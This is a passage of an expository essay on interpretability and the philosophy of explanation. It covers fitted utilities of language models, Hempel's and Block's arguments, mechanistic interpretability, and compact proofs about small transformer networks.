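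Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that a system is aiming for it. In one experiment, researchers enlarged the target area in a small grid, and the score of the best behaviour fell because more behaviours would now have succeeded by accident.

The score shows little about what is inside the system. For a utility function that rewards correct answers, the addition network gets the maximum score of log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits per question, if it answers every question correctly. A printed table of the same answers would get the same score. A low score is also inconclusive, because a researcher may have measured the wrong outcome. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence about a system's goals.

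The researchers also warn that the score can become trivial. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because the goal of doing exactly what it does predicts its every action. They therefore think it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs. Unlike MDL, MEG doesn't penalise goals tailored to the behaviour in this way, because it has no term for the length of the utility function. The researchers avoid the problem by letting the utility function depend only on things other than the system's actions, such as the mouse's position.

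Like any behavioural rule, a fitted goal also depends on the input distribution. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might let researchers identify its goals in a way that holds when the input distribution changes, although in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more practical.

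### Fitting preferences to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and the models could answer only A or B. For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick A (or B) regardless of which outcome it stands for.

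They then looked for a single set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their model, the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the gap between the averages, measured against the variation, into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal averages give 50%. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of the choices and tested them on others. Accuracy rose with the size of the model. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

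In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models, with outcomes such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9%.

That is a real pattern by the standards of the last section. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so listing a model's preferred option in every pair takes 124,750 bits. Ranking the outcomes takes only about 3,800 bits. If the ranking predicted 94.4% of the preferences correctly, a statistical code for its errors would add about 39,000 bits, making the total roughly a third of the plain list.

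Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". They offer two kinds of evidence beyond the fit. First, models also tended to name their highest-utility option when they answered open questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models did so over 60% of the time. Second, probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a network's activations, could recover the utilities of outcomes, and did so better in larger models.

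Their most striking result was a set of exchange rates between lives in different countries. They fitted the curve a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. These rates are more sensitive than a ranking to changes in the fitted utilities. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a), so adding 0.9a to b₂ − b₁ multiplies the rate by about 2.5.

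### Preferences that change with the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the country results depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries. When they added a "No preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

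The new finding limits what the fitted rule predicts. The exception "if there is a neutral answer, give it" adds very few bits to the rule but removes the whole hierarchy of countries. This does not refute the original result, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny favouring one country if asked outright. They also argued that models express indifference by always picking the same letter, which their method counts as an even split once the order of the options is swapped.

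The same researchers found that models' answers to ordinary surveys were unstable. They put 180 questions from international opinion polls to five models, sometimes reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before a rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

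Mazeika and colleagues tested the utilities they had estimated against translation, typing errors, different labels and long passages of unrelated computer code, and found them stable. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead changed the task, having models make each choice while reasoning as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 1.2 million choices by five models, the broad order of different kinds of outcome held, but rankings within a kind varied substantially. The median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. These results are compatible with the earlier stability, because the audience for an article might give a model a reason to answer differently, while irrelevant code does not.

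A harder test is whether the fitted preferences predict anything besides answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low in that model's preferences. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which was indistinguishable from chance.

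Other changes to the prompt did affect how well the models wrote. Entries written after an appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%, and entries written to support a harmful cause won 40.5%. Insensitive judges or tasks are therefore unlikely to explain the failure of the preferred outcomes. The utilities fit these results less well than a different short rule, which is that the models respond to what a prompt asks of them and do worse work for harmful causes.

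Utilities fitted to actions may do better. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated them from models' decisions under uncertainty and found that they described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. However, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites other work from the same year that found only moderate coherence in the preferences models reveal through their choices.

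Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. This result concerns the models' estimates of a person's wishes, so it doesn't show that a model's own choices are incoherent. But it is another case in which numerical trade-offs were less consistent than an orderly ranking might suggest.

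### Does good prediction show that a model has beliefs?

According to interpretationism, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that attributing them explains well. If a set of beliefs and desires predicted a language model's behaviour well in every setting, interpretationists would therefore say that the model had them. The view is close to Dennett's. Part of its appeal is that it would be odd to accept behaviour as evidence of belief in people but reject equally good evidence from a machine merely because its parts are unfamiliar.

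Representationalists reply that a belief is an inner state that represents the world and helps to cause behaviour. They can point to the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a gigantic database of possible exchanges. Someone could predict the machine's replies by attributing beliefs to it, although it only looks them up. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) discusses this case and points out that real language models differ, since they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that was not in their training data. Still, the case suggests that attributing beliefs to a system could successfully predict its behaviour even if it had none.

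In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine language models by both standards. They argue that language models meet five conditions for inner representations, drawn from different philosophical theories. Two of these conditions are that inner states carry information about the world and that they help cause the system's behaviour. One of their examples is a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

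A successful probe shows that a network contains information but not that the network uses it, as Millière and Buckner explain. To establish use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In one study they cite, erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. The probes for utilities in *Utility Engineering* need the same kind of follow-up before a representationalist can count what the probes found as desires.

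Representations are not enough on either view, because beliefs and desires must also guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that, for an interpretationist, the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive. The writing competitions count against attributing one desire to the models, since it would be strange for a desire never to affect how hard a model works. The competitions don't rule out other desires, such as a desire to do what the prompt asks.

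Whether a model has beliefs is a separate question from whether anyone understands it. If interpretationism is correct, a person who has found the right attributions knows what the model believes and wants but, as with the addition rule, may not know how the weights produce even a single choice. If representationalism is correct, a model may have beliefs that nobody has discovered. A network also doesn't need to have beliefs for people to understand it. Nanda and colleagues explained how their network adds without attributing any beliefs to it.

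People can change a model's preferences without understanding how it produces them. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions held out of training. They trained the model on the answers they wanted and did not need to find out which of its weights had produced the old ones.

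## The view that understanding requires a mechanism

Someone who retrains a language model until it gives the answers they want has changed its behaviour without learning how it works. On the mechanism view, that person does not understand the model, and neither does someone who can predict its answers from a short rule. The main arguments for this view predate today's neural networks and come from a dispute in the philosophy of science about whether being able to predict an event is enough to explain it.

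### Predictions that explain nothing

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that scientists explain an event by deducing that it occurs from at least one law and some particular circumstances. To explain why a copper rod grew longer, a physicist might cite the law that copper expands when heated and the fact that someone heated the rod. A physicist who knew both in advance could have used the same deduction to predict the change. Hempel therefore held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether people already know that the event has happened.

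If Hempel was right, every explanation could have served as a prediction, and every prediction of the same kind could serve as an explanation. A defender of compact rules needs the second claim, which Hempel himself came to regard as open to question. In 1965 he discussed the small white spots that appear inside the cheeks before the measles rash. A doctor can use the spots to predict the rash, but it would be strange to say they explain it.

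Hempel thought understanding too subjective to be a central topic in the philosophy of science. But he held that deducing an event from laws lets people understand it, because the deduction shows that the event was to be expected. Chirimuuta (2020) points out in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* that this view ties both explanation and understanding to successful prediction.

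The best-known counterexample is a flagpole, which philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length

s = h / tan θ.

With the sun at 30°, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and the deduction explains why the shadow is that long. But the same law gives h = s × tan θ, so anyone who measures the shadow can deduce that the pole is ten metres high. This deduction also has the form Hempel asked for, and its conclusion is correct, but the pole is ten metres high because someone built it that way, not because of its shadow.

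A sharp drop in a barometer's reading usually precedes a storm, but it does not explain the storm. A fall in air pressure causes both, so jamming the barometer's needle would not prevent the storm.

People could make both mistakes about the addition network. Given the answer 37 and b = 50, anyone can work out that a was (37 − 50) mod 113, which is 100, but the network's answer did not cause someone to enter 100. If engineers train a second network that also answers every question correctly, "the second network gives the same answer as the first" is a short and perfectly accurate predictive rule. But the networks agree because they received the same question and similar training, and changing one network's answer would not change the other's.

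Someone who uses the rule (a + b) mod 113 to predict a network's answer from the question makes neither mistake, because the question causes the answer. The flagpole and barometer examples are therefore objections only to rules that merely correlate with a network's outputs, either because they run from effect to cause or because they connect two effects of a common cause.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave another example, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. The rule "No man who takes these pills becomes pregnant" is true and correctly predicts that he won't become pregnant, although the pills have nothing to do with it. The compression view handles this case well, because "No man becomes pregnant" is shorter and covers more people, so MDL would favour the rule that doesn't mention the pills. It can't handle the barometer example this way, because the reading can take fewer bits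 to describe than the state of the atmosphere.

### Causes, and the parts between them

Salmon first tried to repair Hempel's account with statistics. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but for someone who already knows the air pressure, the reading adds nothing:

P(storm | pressure, reading) = P(storm | pressure).

By 1984 he had concluded that statistical relations were not enough to explain an event, and that an explanation must trace the physical processes that lead to it. An explanation that omits part of the causal chain is therefore incomplete. By this standard the addition rule cannot explain an answer, however accurate the rule is, because it leaves out the steps between the question and the answer.

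James Woodward's account, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is less demanding, requiring only that an explanation show what would have happened if things had been different. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the corresponding test for causes: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. For example, shortening a flagpole shortens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by sloping the ground doesn't change the pole.

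The addition rule meets Woodward's condition because it gives the answer the network would have produced for any other question. Chirimuuta reaches a similar conclusion about neural networks that scientists use to predict how brain cells respond to images. These networks can predict how a cell would have responded to a different image, but they reveal nothing about the process that leads from the eye to the cell. So one can accept Woodward's account of explanation without accepting that every explanation needs a mechanism.

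Whether a directly causes the answer depends on which variables we consider. If they are only a, b and the answer, changing a changes the answer directly. If they also include the activations in the network's last stage, changing a while holding those activations fixed leaves the answer at 37. The activations are then the direct cause, and the rule contains no information about how changing them would affect the answer.

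In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) set a stricter condition. They hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to the parts of the mechanism behind it, or to what those parts do, and the mathematical relations between the variables plausibly correspond to causal relations between the parts. A model that fails this test may predict well, but they would say that it only redescribes the phenomenon.

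The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 illustrate the difference. As The Transmitter notes, they described the electrical pulse of a nerve cell with four variables and a handful of parameters. But Hodgkin and Huxley did not claim to have explained how the cell's membrane produces the pulse. Researchers later found the protein channels that open and close to let charged atoms through, and could then say what the variables stood for in the cell.

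On this view, the rule (a + b) mod 113 counts as understanding only if the addition and the division by 113 map onto something the network does, as a and b map onto its inputs. Early in training, when the network relied on memorised answers, these operations had no such mapping. Nanda and colleagues supplied one for the fully trained network by finding the activations that place numbers on circles.

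The mapping requirement therefore excludes every rule that relates only inputs to outputs, including rules that get the direction of causation right. This makes the requirement controversial. Almost everyone agrees that the length of a shadow doesn't explain the height of the flagpole, but many philosophers deny that every explanation has to describe parts.

### Block's machine

The imaginary machine from the last section, which looks up its replies, provides another argument for looking inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is just a matter of behaviour. He began with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, and fixed its obvious faults.

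One fault is that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply. He also required sensible replies to anything anyone might type, not only to the questions somebody happened to ask. He defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, and he specified a capacity because an intelligent system might be paralysed or prefer not to answer.

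Block's machine meets this definition. In his thought experiment, programmers have recorded every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. After the person's next remark, it keeps only the recordings that match the whole exchange so far, and picks again. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster. He concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour.

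No one could build this machine. Suppose the person makes 50 remarks in the hour and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities. Even with one stored reply for each possible history, the machine would need around 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument only requires the machine to be conceivable, because he is arguing against a definition.

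Block's argument about a machine made of a vast table also applies to compact rules, however accurate they are. A person uses the rule to predict the machine's output, and a short rule can describe the output of a machine that has a long table inside it. The rule (a + b) mod 113, for example, would predict the answers equally well whether they came from a printed list or from a network that adds, so knowing the rule doesn't show which one produced them.

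A defender of compact rules could reply that real systems have limited storage. If a machine answers far more questions than it could store answers to, it must be exploiting some regularity, so we can infer something about its internals from its behaviour and size together. This is a good reply for long conversations, but it fails for the addition network, whose weights have ample room for the complete table of answers. Ruling out a table also leaves many other possibilities. Weizenbaum's program was tiny, and Block considers it totally without intelligence, although a determined questioner would soon have exposed it.

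Block's conclusion is also about the machine's intelligence, so a further argument is needed to show anything about whether someone who studies the machine understands it. As with Dennett's two ways of producing bar code, a person who knows only the behaviour doesn't know which process produces it. That means they lack understanding only if understanding a system includes knowing how it works, which is the point in dispute.

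Even the knowledge Block asks for can be quite coarse. He imagines Martians who behave as humans do but whose minds work on different principles, and he thinks it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent. So someone who wants to know whether a system is intelligent may need to rule out a table of stored replies, but may not need to know the rest of the mechanism. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that a machine using such a table lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

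### What interpretability researchers ask for

Interpretability researchers have deliberately adopted the demand for mechanisms. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by looking for its functional organisation: what its working parts do and how they act together. These parts need not be the neurons and layers that engineers specified, because training can organise neurons into groups that nobody planned.

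Their main example is an investigation of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found that some of its neurons responded to curves. They generated the images that activated each neuron most, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the connections back towards the input. Neurons that detect edges fed others that detect lines, which fed the curve detectors. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 weights. To check that the neurons were not responding to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. One of them then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the same design, and it responded to images much as the original did. A person who knew only the rule "these neurons respond to curves" might have built a curve detector, but would have had no reason to build it in these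 stages.

Kästner and Crook also argue that knowing the parts helps people predict failures. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, would classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" on it. They say ordinary testing could not have anticipated this, but it made sense once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written words. The case supports the mechanism view less than it seems to, because anyone who has heard about the labels can add "unless there is writing in the picture" to a compact rule and predict many of the failures without knowing about the neurons. Looking inside the network is valuable here as a way to discover the exception.

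In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability so that an explanation qualifies only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

| Term | What the explanation must do | What this excludes | Does (a + b) mod 113 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Concern the network itself | Explanations of a chatbot by the software around the network, such as its search tools | Yes |
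| Ontic | Refer to things that really exist | Handy fictions and rules of thumb | Only for the inputs and outputs |
| Causal-mechanistic | Trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps | Correlations, general laws, and purposes such as "it wants the cheese" | No |
| Falsifiable | Be open to refutation by some possible observation | Claims that fit any result | Yes, since one wrong answer would refute it |

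The addition rule is about the network and easy to refute, so it fails mainly because it contains no steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a way to measure that failure. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations over a chosen input distribution. The addition rule can be perfectly faithful behaviourally, but it predicts no intermediate values to compare with the activations.

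The definition assumes that the network contains something definite for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned structures. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a complex system into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and a part they treat as a single unit at one level has its own mechanism at the level below.

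This gives compact rules a role in explanation that the mapping requirement seemed to rule out. Suppose engineers built the addition network into a larger machine that encodes messages. An explanation of that machine could properly include the statement that one part adds modulo 113. The rule would then describe a component of the machine's mechanism, even though it leaves out the network's own mechanism. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating behaviour and mechanism as rival subjects, since unusual errors can reveal which algorithm a system uses.

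### Changing the parts

Mechanists put particular weight on interventions, because a probe cannot show whether a network uses the information that the probe reads. Activation patching, which Millière and Buckner describe, is one way to test this. Researchers give a language model the prompt "The capital of France is", which it answers with "Paris", and save its activations. They then give it "The capital of Germany is", which it normally answers with "Berlin", but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the France prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine the answer.

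A compact rule such as "it names the capital of the country in the prompt" wrongly predicts "Berlin" for the final run. The patch changes the network's answer but not the prompt, so no rule that depends only on the prompt can predict the answers both with and without the patch. This refutes the claim that an input–output rule is all there is to know about the network, even when the rule describes a real causal relation. The rule may still explain the answers of an unaltered network.

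### Explanations that describe no mechanism

Some philosophers of neuroscience reject the premise that explanations must describe mechanisms. In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), Chirimuuta argues that explanations of what brain cells compute are a distinct kind, to which the mapping requirement does not apply. For example, many cells in the visual system respond to light at the centre of a small region and are inhibited by light around the centre. Neighbouring points in natural scenes tend to be about equally bright, so cells that each signalled the brightness of one point would mostly duplicate their neighbours' signals. Signalling differences in brightness wastes less of the cells' capacity. This efficient-coding explanation gives a reason why the cells compute this function and not another, and it would hold for any wiring that computed the same function.

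Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, defends another kind of explanation, in which a simplified model shows why differences between systems don't matter. As the current into them increases, nerve cells with different sets of protein channels can start firing in the same way. Mathematicians can reduce detailed models of these cells to one simple model, which explains the shared behaviour because it leaves out the channels.

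A similar question arises about the addition network. If researchers train many such networks from different random weights and all of them answer 37 to 100 + 50, someone might ask why they agree. A good answer is that training penalised every other response, whatever the starting weights. A description of the circles inside one of the networks would not explain the agreement.

But (a + b) mod 113 does not contain that answer either. The explanation needs a fact about training, just as the efficient-coding explanation needs facts about natural scenes and the cost of signals. These cases count against the claim that only mechanisms explain, but they don't show that a predictive rule explains anything by itself.

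Mechanists can also dispute the cases. Kaplan (2011) argues in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* that computational models explain a phenomenon only to the extent that they describe the mechanisms that produce it. Other models, on his view, only describe or predict it accurately. One could add that efficiency explains what cells do only because evolution, a causal process, favoured efficient cells. Williams and colleagues observe that much of this dispute depends on how broadly people define "mechanism".

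### Prediction against understanding in neuroscience

Chirimuuta's argument against equating prediction with understanding doesn't rely on mechanisms. Her 2020 paper compares several generations of decoders, programs that translate the activity of brain cells into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. One from 1986 assumes that each cell in the motor cortex fires most strongly for one direction of movement. The program adds up the cells' preferred directions, giving more weight to cells that fire more. If the cells that prefer "down" have a total weight of 5 and those that prefer "left" have a total weight of 2, the arm moves in a direction about 22 degrees to the left of straight down.

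Some of the program's assumptions are false, such as that the cells' preferred directions are evenly spread. Scientists nevertheless used this kind of decoder for nearly three decades. Newer decoders based on neural networks are faster and more accurate, but their builders cannot describe, even roughly, how the cells' firing relates to the movement. The same thing happened with vision, where, unlike simpler models, a network trained on cells' responses to films of random noise could also predict their responses to natural scenes fairly well.

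Chirimuuta judges these models by the philosopher Henk de Regt's test, which counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The 1986 decoder passes this test, but the neural networks fail it. A follower of Hempel would say the networks have solved the problem, since they predict how the cells respond. Chirimuuta replies that the networks show what to expect but not why the cells use this code instead of another. She concludes that prediction and understanding trade off in this field, and expects the same wherever a system is too complicated for a simple model to predict well.

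This conclusion counts against Hempel's view but not against compact rules. In her examples, the short model provides understanding, while the model with a huge number of weights only predicts. Neither describes the mechanism in the brain. The addition rule easily meets de Regt's test, since anyone can see that increasing a by one increases the answer by one, or returns it to zero if it was 112.

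Kästner and Crook are more hopeful that accurate networks can also provide understanding. They expect that researchers who work out a network's learned structure will sometimes be able to rebuild it as a transparent model. Chirimuuta doubts that this would remove the trade-off. She argues that even if scientists could write out the function a trained network computes, it would have too many terms for them to see how a change in one would affect the result. The curve detectors show that people can summarise some circuits of 50,000 weights in a few sentences, but these detectors are one small part of one network.

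She also accepts that false models can provide understanding, because a model that reproduced every feature of the brain would be as hard to comprehend as the brain. This conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that explanations be ontic. A defender of the requirement could reply that the 1986 decoder is useful only where it is close enough to the truth, and that its falsehoods contribute nothing to understanding. But Chirimuuta is surely right that scientists have to leave things out. A mechanist who agrees has to say how much of a mechanism a person can leave out and still understand it.

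## The view that understanding is a short account of the mechanism

If any account of a mechanism has to omit details for people to follow it, description length offers a way to decide how much to omit. Some interpretability researchers agree with the mechanists that we need an account of what happens inside a network, but they also want the account to be short. They use description length as the compression view does, but apply it to the network's computation instead of its answers.

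To use the yardstick, a researcher has to decide what should be short, and the obvious choice gives an absurd result.

### Why the shortest description may be useless

The obvious choice is the shortest program that prints the network's weights. For the addition network, a strong candidate is the script that trained it. The script contains the network's design, the training procedure and a starting value for the random-number generator, which determines the initial weights and the training questions. Suppose the script takes 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes. Running it on a computer that repeats its calculations exactly reproduces all the weights, which take over 7 million bits to write out.

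Yet someone who reads the script learns almost nothing about how the network adds. Changing one or two characters, to cut the training rounds from 40,000 to 5,000, produces a network that has memorised its training questions. A reader has to run the script and study the trained network to find out which kind it is.

One response is to charge for running time as well as length. The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a measure of this kind. If a program p of ℓ(p) bits prints the data x after t(p) steps, then

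Kt(x) = min_p [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)],

where the minimum is over all programs that print x. The logarithm comes from blind search. Someone who tries out programs until one prints x has to do about twice as much work for every extra bit in the program, and also twice as much if the program takes twice as long to run. A bit of length and a doubling of time therefore cost the same.

This measure rules out programs that take astronomically long, such as one that searches through every possible set of weights, but it hardly affects the training script. Training the addition network takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, and the logarithm of that number is about 48, so the script's score rises from 40,000 to 40,048, still far below 7 million.

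Jason Gross, who led the work on compact proofs, thinks running time should count much more heavily against an explanation. He argues that an explanation should compress the trace, which is the full record of every step the network takes when run over all its data. The addition network's trace for all 12,769 questions contains about 8 billion multiplications. By his standard, an explanation is good if it lets someone reach the same conclusion about the network in far fewer steps. The training script does very badly, because running it takes about 36,000 times as many multiplications as running the finished network on every question.

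### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested this idea on the small networks that pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 of them from different random starting weights, and on average the networks answered 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly. They then asked how little computation they needed to prove that a network's accuracy was at least some value b.

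Each of their proofs combines a program that calculates b from the network's weights with a human-written mathematical argument that the program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so the researchers measure a proof's length by how much computation the program takes.

At one extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is trivial but useless. At the other, a computer can prove the exact accuracy by running the network on all of the roughly 17 million sequences and counting the right answers. This brute-force proof requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Someone who knows only the compact predictive rule "it returns the largest number" can't find a shorter proof than this, because that rule is what they are trying to prove. They also need to know something about how the network works.

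Each of these networks has a single attention head, which gives every number in the sequence a share of attention and adds up information from the numbers in proportion to their shares. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so 50 gets about 77% of the attention in the sequence 50, 49, 20, 10. The head also copies whatever it attends to into the output, so the largest number usually gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

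The researchers' next proof, which they call cubic, uses only a little of this. The head averages information, so a sequence with two different smaller numbers falls between the sequences made by replacing one of those numbers with the other. If the network is right about 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10, and about the few similar sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right about 50, 20, 30, 10. A computer therefore has to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. The number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the calculation takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. The guarantee drops to 95.3%, because the researchers count a sequence as wrong whenever the argument doesn't prove that the network gets it right.

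To shorten the proof further, they used more of the mechanism. They treated all numbers well below the largest as one group and checked only the worst case in the group. They also replaced the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which a number's score rises with its size, regardless of which number comes last in the sequence.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
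| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row shows how knowing a mechanism can improve a guarantee without extra computation. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 0 and 10 to a score when the largest number is odd, and 10 and 0 when it is even, so the total is always 10. Taking the worst case for each part separately guarantees only that the total is at least 0. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on the largest number can add that part's average value for each largest number to the first part before taking the worst case, and recover the 10.

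Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, and they left fewer facts about the network to be filled in by measurement. The brute-force proof left about a billion such values, the cubic proof about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs between 4,000 and 8,000.

They also found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention scores fitted a single pattern more closely. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, this fit accounted for 41% of the variation. This is expected because the researchers assume that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover does the greatest possible harm. A false explanation therefore weakens the guarantee without making it false.

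The evidence is narrower than the number of strategies suggests, because 100 of the 102 combine the same few techniques and all of them concern one easy task. The researchers had already worked out the mechanism for that task by other means, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight. The experiment shows that knowing a mechanism can shorten a proof, but it provides less support for the converse, that someone who has a short proof understands the mechanism.

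### Errors that compound

The worst-case assumption is also the main obstacle to larger proofs. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices of weights. Replacing the finished table with a single pattern introduces only a small error. But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues also tried replacing each of the four with a single pattern before multiplying. They then had to assume that the four small errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the guarantee worthless.

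For example, ten thousand errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, usually add up to around 100 in absolute value, but in the worst case they add up to 10,000. Ruling out the worst case requires a proof that the errors don't all have the same sign. The researchers suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why they don't.

Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. Wu and colleagues applied it to networks that had learned group operations, a family that includes modular addition, and found that a more detailed account of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee for the same length of proof. People still had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe instead. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activations in many layers of the first using one shared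 list of features. If the description is off by at most ε in one layer, the error in the next layer is at most

K × ε + δ,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and δ is the new error introduced there. If every layer could triple a difference, an error in the first would be 81 times as large four layers later.

The researchers tried the recipe on a 33-million-parameter network that writes simple stories. They obtained informative bounds for individual layers of one kind but not for the whole network. Much of the new error arises where several features affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the input to a typical neuron. Penalising such mixtures during training raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the crosscoder's description. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each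 neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in one layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. Training can therefore make descriptions easier to reason about, but the best ones are still too inaccurate for a proof about a whole language model.

### How surprising is it?

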